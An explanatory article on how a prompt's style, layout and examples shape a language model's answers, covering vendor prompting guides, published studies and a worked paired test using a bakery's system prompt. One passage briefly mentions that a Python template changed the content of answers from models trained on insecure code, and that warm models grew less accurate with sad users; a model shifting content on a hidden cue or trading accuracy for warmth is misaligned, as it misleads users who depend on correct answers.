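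Models can also copy features that nobody meant to teach. If a bakery takes its sample replies from a file of complaints, and every reply begins with an apology, the model may apologise to a customer who only wants to know the opening hours. Google's *Include few-shot examples* warns that models may pick up such unintended patterns if the examples come without clear instructions.

A model may also pick up style from its own earlier text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that during longer tasks the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other AI agents, into its final answer. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to write the final answer afresh for its reader.

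In a chat, a model does not always continue in the style of the user's message, because the two speakers may write quite differently. If the training conversations paired hastily typed questions with polished answers, the model will probably not copy a user's slang or spelling mistakes. Developers who want the model to adapt to its users can instruct it to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to match the user's tone "within professional bounds" and to avoid profanity unless the user asks for it or has clearly established it as appropriate.

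### Responding to a learned cue

A stylistic cue in a prompt can produce an answer that looks nothing like the prompt. Suppose that in a company's training data, questions containing mathematical notation always had long, formal answers and all other questions had short, friendly ones. The model may learn to treat notation as a signal for formality, so a customer who asks about "½ kg" of flour might get a long, formal answer. Responding to a cue is different from continuing the prompt's style. A model that continued the style of a rude message would be rude back, while a model that had learned from customer-service conversations would probably apologise.

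A cue can affect the content of an answer as well as its tone. The Python template affected the content of answers from models trained on insecure code, and a user's sadness did the same for several of the warm models.

People who fine-tune their own models can create cues deliberately, such as the source labels in Ramu and colleagues' training texts, and then put them in a prompt to get the matching style. People who use a commercial model don't know what its training data contained and can only look for cues by experiment. They may also trigger one without realising it, for instance by pasting a customer's formula into a prompt. This is hard to trace because the prompt contains no request for the style that appears.

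### Asking for the style

The most obvious way to set a model's style is to ask for it directly, but the wording of the request matters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that labels such as "friendly" and "empathetic" can be ambiguous, and recommends describing the writing choices instead, such as how directly to state the answer, when to acknowledge a problem and whether to reassure the user. Describing specific choices may also be safer, because in the warmth experiments the system prompt that made models less accurate asked for a whole character.

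Anthropic advises developers to describe what they want instead of what they don't want. In its example, a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" replaces a ban on Markdown, the symbols that chatbots use to mark headings, bold type and lists. It also recommends giving reasons. According to Anthropic, explaining that a speech program will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce ellipses is more effective than just writing "NEVER use ellipses". A model given the reason might also leave out other symbols that are hard to pronounce.

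Accidental requests often come from text the prompt writer has forgotten. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, where programmers leave guidance for coding agents. OpenAI strongly recommends checking all the files the model can read. For example, a rule meant to keep code comments short could also shorten the model's explanations.

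Old instructions can also cause problems when the model changes. Anthropic publishes prompt text that discourages lists and bold type, but warns that this text can suppress useful structure in Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats its answers less than earlier models. OpenAI suggests checking whether "Be concise" is still useful with GPT-5.6, because the model is briefer by default. Claude Opus 5, however, writes longer answers than its predecessors, and Anthropic recommends explicitly asking it to be concise.

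Knowing how a style got into an answer helps in choosing a fix. Removing the bullets from a prompt may help if the model is continuing the prompt's layout, but it won't cancel an instruction in a forgotten file. More than one explanation often applies. Google's half-written outline gave the model a pattern to continue, but a reader would also take it as a request for bullets.

### What developers advise, and on what evidence

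Of the three companies, Anthropic gives the most direct advice about matching a prompt's style to the wanted output. It says the formatting of a prompt "might influence" the answer, and suggests making the prompt look as much like the wanted output as possible if other methods have failed. For instance, removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce the amount of Markdown in the answer. Anthropic gave nearly the same advice for Claude 4. It gives no figures, so developers can't tell how large the effect is or whether it has changed between generations of models.

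OpenAI instead recommends telling GPT-6 Astra in the prompt to write clear paragraphs, because it says the model tends to use lists, tables and Markdown. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* uses Markdown headings and bullets, though one of those bullets forbids Markdown in the answer. Google recommends dividing prompts for Gemini 3 with Markdown headings or XML-style tags (labels in angle brackets that mark where each part begins and ends). A layout that helps the model find its instructions could also encourage it to lay out its answer in the same way. XML-style tags might avoid this problem, since they separate the parts of a prompt without making it look like a document written for people, but the guides don't report testing this.

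All three companies recommend example answers but disagree somewhat about how many to use and when. Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Google advises including consistently formatted examples in every prompt, but warns that too many can make the answers follow them too closely. One of its guides says that clear examples can replace instructions, while the other says that instructions should always accompany them. Including instructions is safer when the examples share an accidental feature, like the bakery's apologies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends keeping only the examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault.

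The companies also agree that developers should use less emphasis. OpenAI reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, and Google tells users of Gemini 3 to avoid "overly persuasive language". Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts and may use the tool too often. Anthropic does not claim that capitals in a prompt also make the answer sound more forceful.

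The companies don't always follow this advice themselves. Anthropic's prompt block against lists contains "DO NOT" and "NEVER", and Google's suggested instruction for Gemini 3 Flash to use the current date provided contains "MUST". The guides give no reason for the capitals. These may be rules without exceptions, or the emphasis may still work.

Of this advice, only OpenAI's recommendation to shorten prompts is supported by figures. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41% to 66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and advises developers to test changes on their own tasks. The tests didn't separate the effect of repeated instructions from that of examples or tool descriptions. They give developers a reason to delete repetition, but because they measured coding scores, they provide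 little evidence about tone.

The companies can test their models on a large scale, so they may well have better evidence that they haven't published. Until they do, their advice on prompt style is best treated as a list of things to try.

### Experiments on format and tone

Early experiments found that a prompt's format had large effects on accuracy. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, gave four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same content in plain text, Markdown, and two structured-data formats, JSON and YAML. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, one GPT-3.5 model scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a GPT-4 model did better with Markdown (81.2%) than with JSON (73.9%). The largest gap was on a set of programming problems, where another version of GPT-4 solved 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with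 JSON.

He and colleagues compared each model's best format with its worst after seeing the scores, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. But a gap of 54 points is far too large to explain this way. The reversal between models also means that a format that suited one model could be a poor choice for its successor.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) made much smaller changes. They gave ChatGPT 11,000 items, most of them texts to classify, such as by whether they were sarcastic. Adding a single space to the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. A drop of 0.2 points is 22 items, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Opening with "Hello" or ending with "Thank you" lowered accuracy to 78.0%. The models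 in both studies are now several generations old, so these figures don't show how much format matters to a current model.

Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, took questions with no correct answer and rewrote them in nine styles. The questions were about values, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness. They sent each version to GPT-4.1 in a separate session. GPT-4.1 also rated, from 0 to 5, how close each rewritten question was to the original in meaning, and then how close the answers were. The last column of the table describes the answers to one question, which asked the model to rank six values such as safety, equality and individual freedom.

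| Style of prompt | Similarity of questions | Similarity of answers | Answer to the ranking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 | New order, no reasons |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 | Several sets of priorities, no single list |
| Conversational | 4.83 | 3.39 | Several sample rankings |
| Different layout | 4.89 | 3.44 | Bare list with a new first choice |
| Assigned role | 4.78 | 3.67 | Much the same order, with reasons |
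| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 | Formal wording, new first choice |

Some of these answers resemble their prompts. Jargon in the prompt led to formal wording in the answer, and Sotic and Kamps also noticed similarities between prompts and answers in surface measures of the text. In contrast, the aggressive prompt, which had no courtesies, led to a change in content because the answer no longer included reasons.

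But the scores can't show that tone caused these changes. A chatbot often answers the same question differently when asked twice, and Sotic and Kamps don't report how similar two answers to an unchanged prompt would be. If that figure were also about 3.5, the rewriting would have had no effect. The sample is also small. The paper mentions 15 questions, but its averages are only possible with a different number, such as 18. With 18 questions, the difference of 0.11 between polite and aggressive prompts has a standard error of about 0.4, so it could easily be chance. The larger gap between an assigned role and jargon could easily be chance too, and the jargon had also changed the meaning of some questions. Sotic and Kamps describe the work as exploratory and point out that a model judging its own answers may be biased.

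*Prompting patterns*, a one-page abstract by Yesilyurt, describes an experiment on anxious language in which GPT-4o mini wrote texts on subjects such as parenthood, work and death. The prompts either described a scenario or gave the model a character to play, in neutral or anxious wording. Anxious character prompts led to more personal pronouns and anxiety-related words, while neutral prompts led to fewer negative emotion words.

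The abstract does not give the number of texts or the size of the differences. It supports the modest claim that a prompt's emotional vocabulary affected the vocabulary of one small model. Asking a model to play an anxious person is close to asking for anxious language, so the result is weak evidence that a model adopts a prompt's tone without being asked. The experiment also does not show that anxious users receive worse advice, because it counted linguistic features and did not check whether the texts were correct.

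### A paired test of two prompts

Anyone who uses a model regularly can measure the effect of a prompt's style directly. Suppose a bakery's system prompt uses headings, bullets and capitals, and the staff wonder whether this layout is why so many answers contain lists. They can test this by rewriting the same instructions as plain paragraphs. For example, "- ALWAYS mention allergens", under the heading "SAFETY", becomes the sentence "Always mention allergens." Both versions must give the same instructions in the same order, and neither should mention lists, because the test would then measure the effect of an explicit request rather than of style.

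The tester collects real customer questions and sends each one once with each prompt, always in a new conversation. The model and its settings stay the same. Before looking at the answers, the tester decides what counts as a list, for example two or more consecutive lines that begin with a bullet or a number. A short program can then do the counting.

The number of questions depends on the size of the difference that matters. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers with lists under the two prompts, the usual approximation for the number of answers per version is

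n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that two equally list-prone prompts would appear to differ in only 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 60% and 40%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

or 95 to be on the safe side. Smaller differences need far more answers.

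| Difference to detect | Answers per version |
|---|---|
| 60% against 40% | 95 |
| 50% against 40% | 385 |
| 90% against 85% | 683 |

The 95 answers should come from 95 different questions. Sending one question 95 times would show only how the prompts affect that question.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but here each question appears in both. Some questions, such as one about the steps for storing sourdough, will produce a list under either prompt, and others will never produce one. These questions say nothing about which prompt causes more lists, so a paired test ignores them and looks only at the questions on which the versions disagree. Suppose the 95 questions give these made-up results:

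| | List with plain prompt | No list with plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List with headed prompt | 33 | 24 |
| No list with headed prompt | 5 | 33 |

The headed prompt produced lists in 57 of 95 answers (60%) and the plain prompt in 38 (40%). The two prompts gave different results on 29 questions, and in 24 of those only the headed prompt produced a list. If layout made no difference, either prompt would be equally likely to produce the list in each of those 29 cases, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 5 would occur only about 0.05% of the time. With this much agreement between the prompts, fewer than 60 questions would have been enough for 80% power. But nobody knows the amount of agreement in advance, so planning for 95 is sensible.

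This result would show that the rewriting as a whole reduced the number of lists, but not whether the bullets, the headings or the capitals had caused them. To separate the effect of bullets from that of capitals, for example, the tester needs four versions of the prompt: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. The result would also apply only to this model and this sort of question.

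### Why accuracy needs its own check

A prompt can improve how an answer looks but make its content worse. If the bakery's plain prompt removes lists, it may also remove a storage step or the name of an allergen, and a program that counts bullets won't detect the omission. Requests for warmth have made some models less accurate, and samples of a brand's voice have made small models worse at following instructions.

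The tester should therefore also mark each answer as right or wrong, ideally without seeing which prompt produced it. If another model does the marking, it needs a reference answer and a list of required facts, because model judges sometimes score one style higher than another. The same paired method works here, but the tester counts the questions where only one prompt led to a correct answer, instead of those where only one prompt led to a list.

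When a prompt changes, someone should read the answers that went from right to wrong as well as check the totals, even if an equal number went from wrong to right. In Salinas and Morstatter's experiment, total accuracy hardly moved although hundreds of answers changed. A company may not care which film reviews a model misclassifies, but it will care if a new prompt corrects ten answers about opening hours and spoils ten about nuts in its food.

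Detecting a change in accuracy also takes a larger sample than detecting a change in appearance. As the first table shows, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes 683 answers per version if the two sets are unrelated. If both versions answer the same questions and differ in correctness on only 9% of them, fewer than 300 questions are enough. A test with 95 questions can show a large change in formatting and still easily miss a five-point loss of accuracy, so finding "no significant difference" in accuracy in such a test is weak evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen.

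### Rewording, adding examples or fine-tuning

Rewording the prompt is the best first step when the problem can be described in a sentence, such as too many lists or too long an introduction, because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. It makes sense to check for old or conflicting instructions first, then ask plainly for the wanted format, and change the prompt's layout only if that fails. Anthropic recommends matching the prompt's style to the wanted output in similar circumstances, but it publishes no measurements, so only a paired test after each change can show whether it worked.

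Liu and colleagues' results with famous authors suggest that examples are more useful when a style is easier to recognise than to describe. The examples should come with clear instructions and cover different subjects, so that the model doesn't copy details such as a customer's name or an apology. The loss of instruction-following in small models is a reason to test the prompt on requests with their own requirements, such as a word limit.

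Fine-tuning is worth considering if a current model still fails the test with several good examples in its prompt, or if the examples would make millions of requests too long and expensive. Ramu and colleagues' merged adapters damaged instruction-following less than samples in the prompt did, so fine-tuning isn't always the riskier choice. But a fine-tuned habit stays in the weights and may spread to other subjects, whereas a sample no longer affects new conversations once it is deleted from the prompt. A fine-tuned model should therefore also be tested on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

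Whichever method a developer chooses, the result may not carry over to another model. OpenAI recommends fixing an application to a particular version of a model and rerunning the tests before switching to another. The bakery could keep its 95 questions for these tests, along with a larger set that has known answers.
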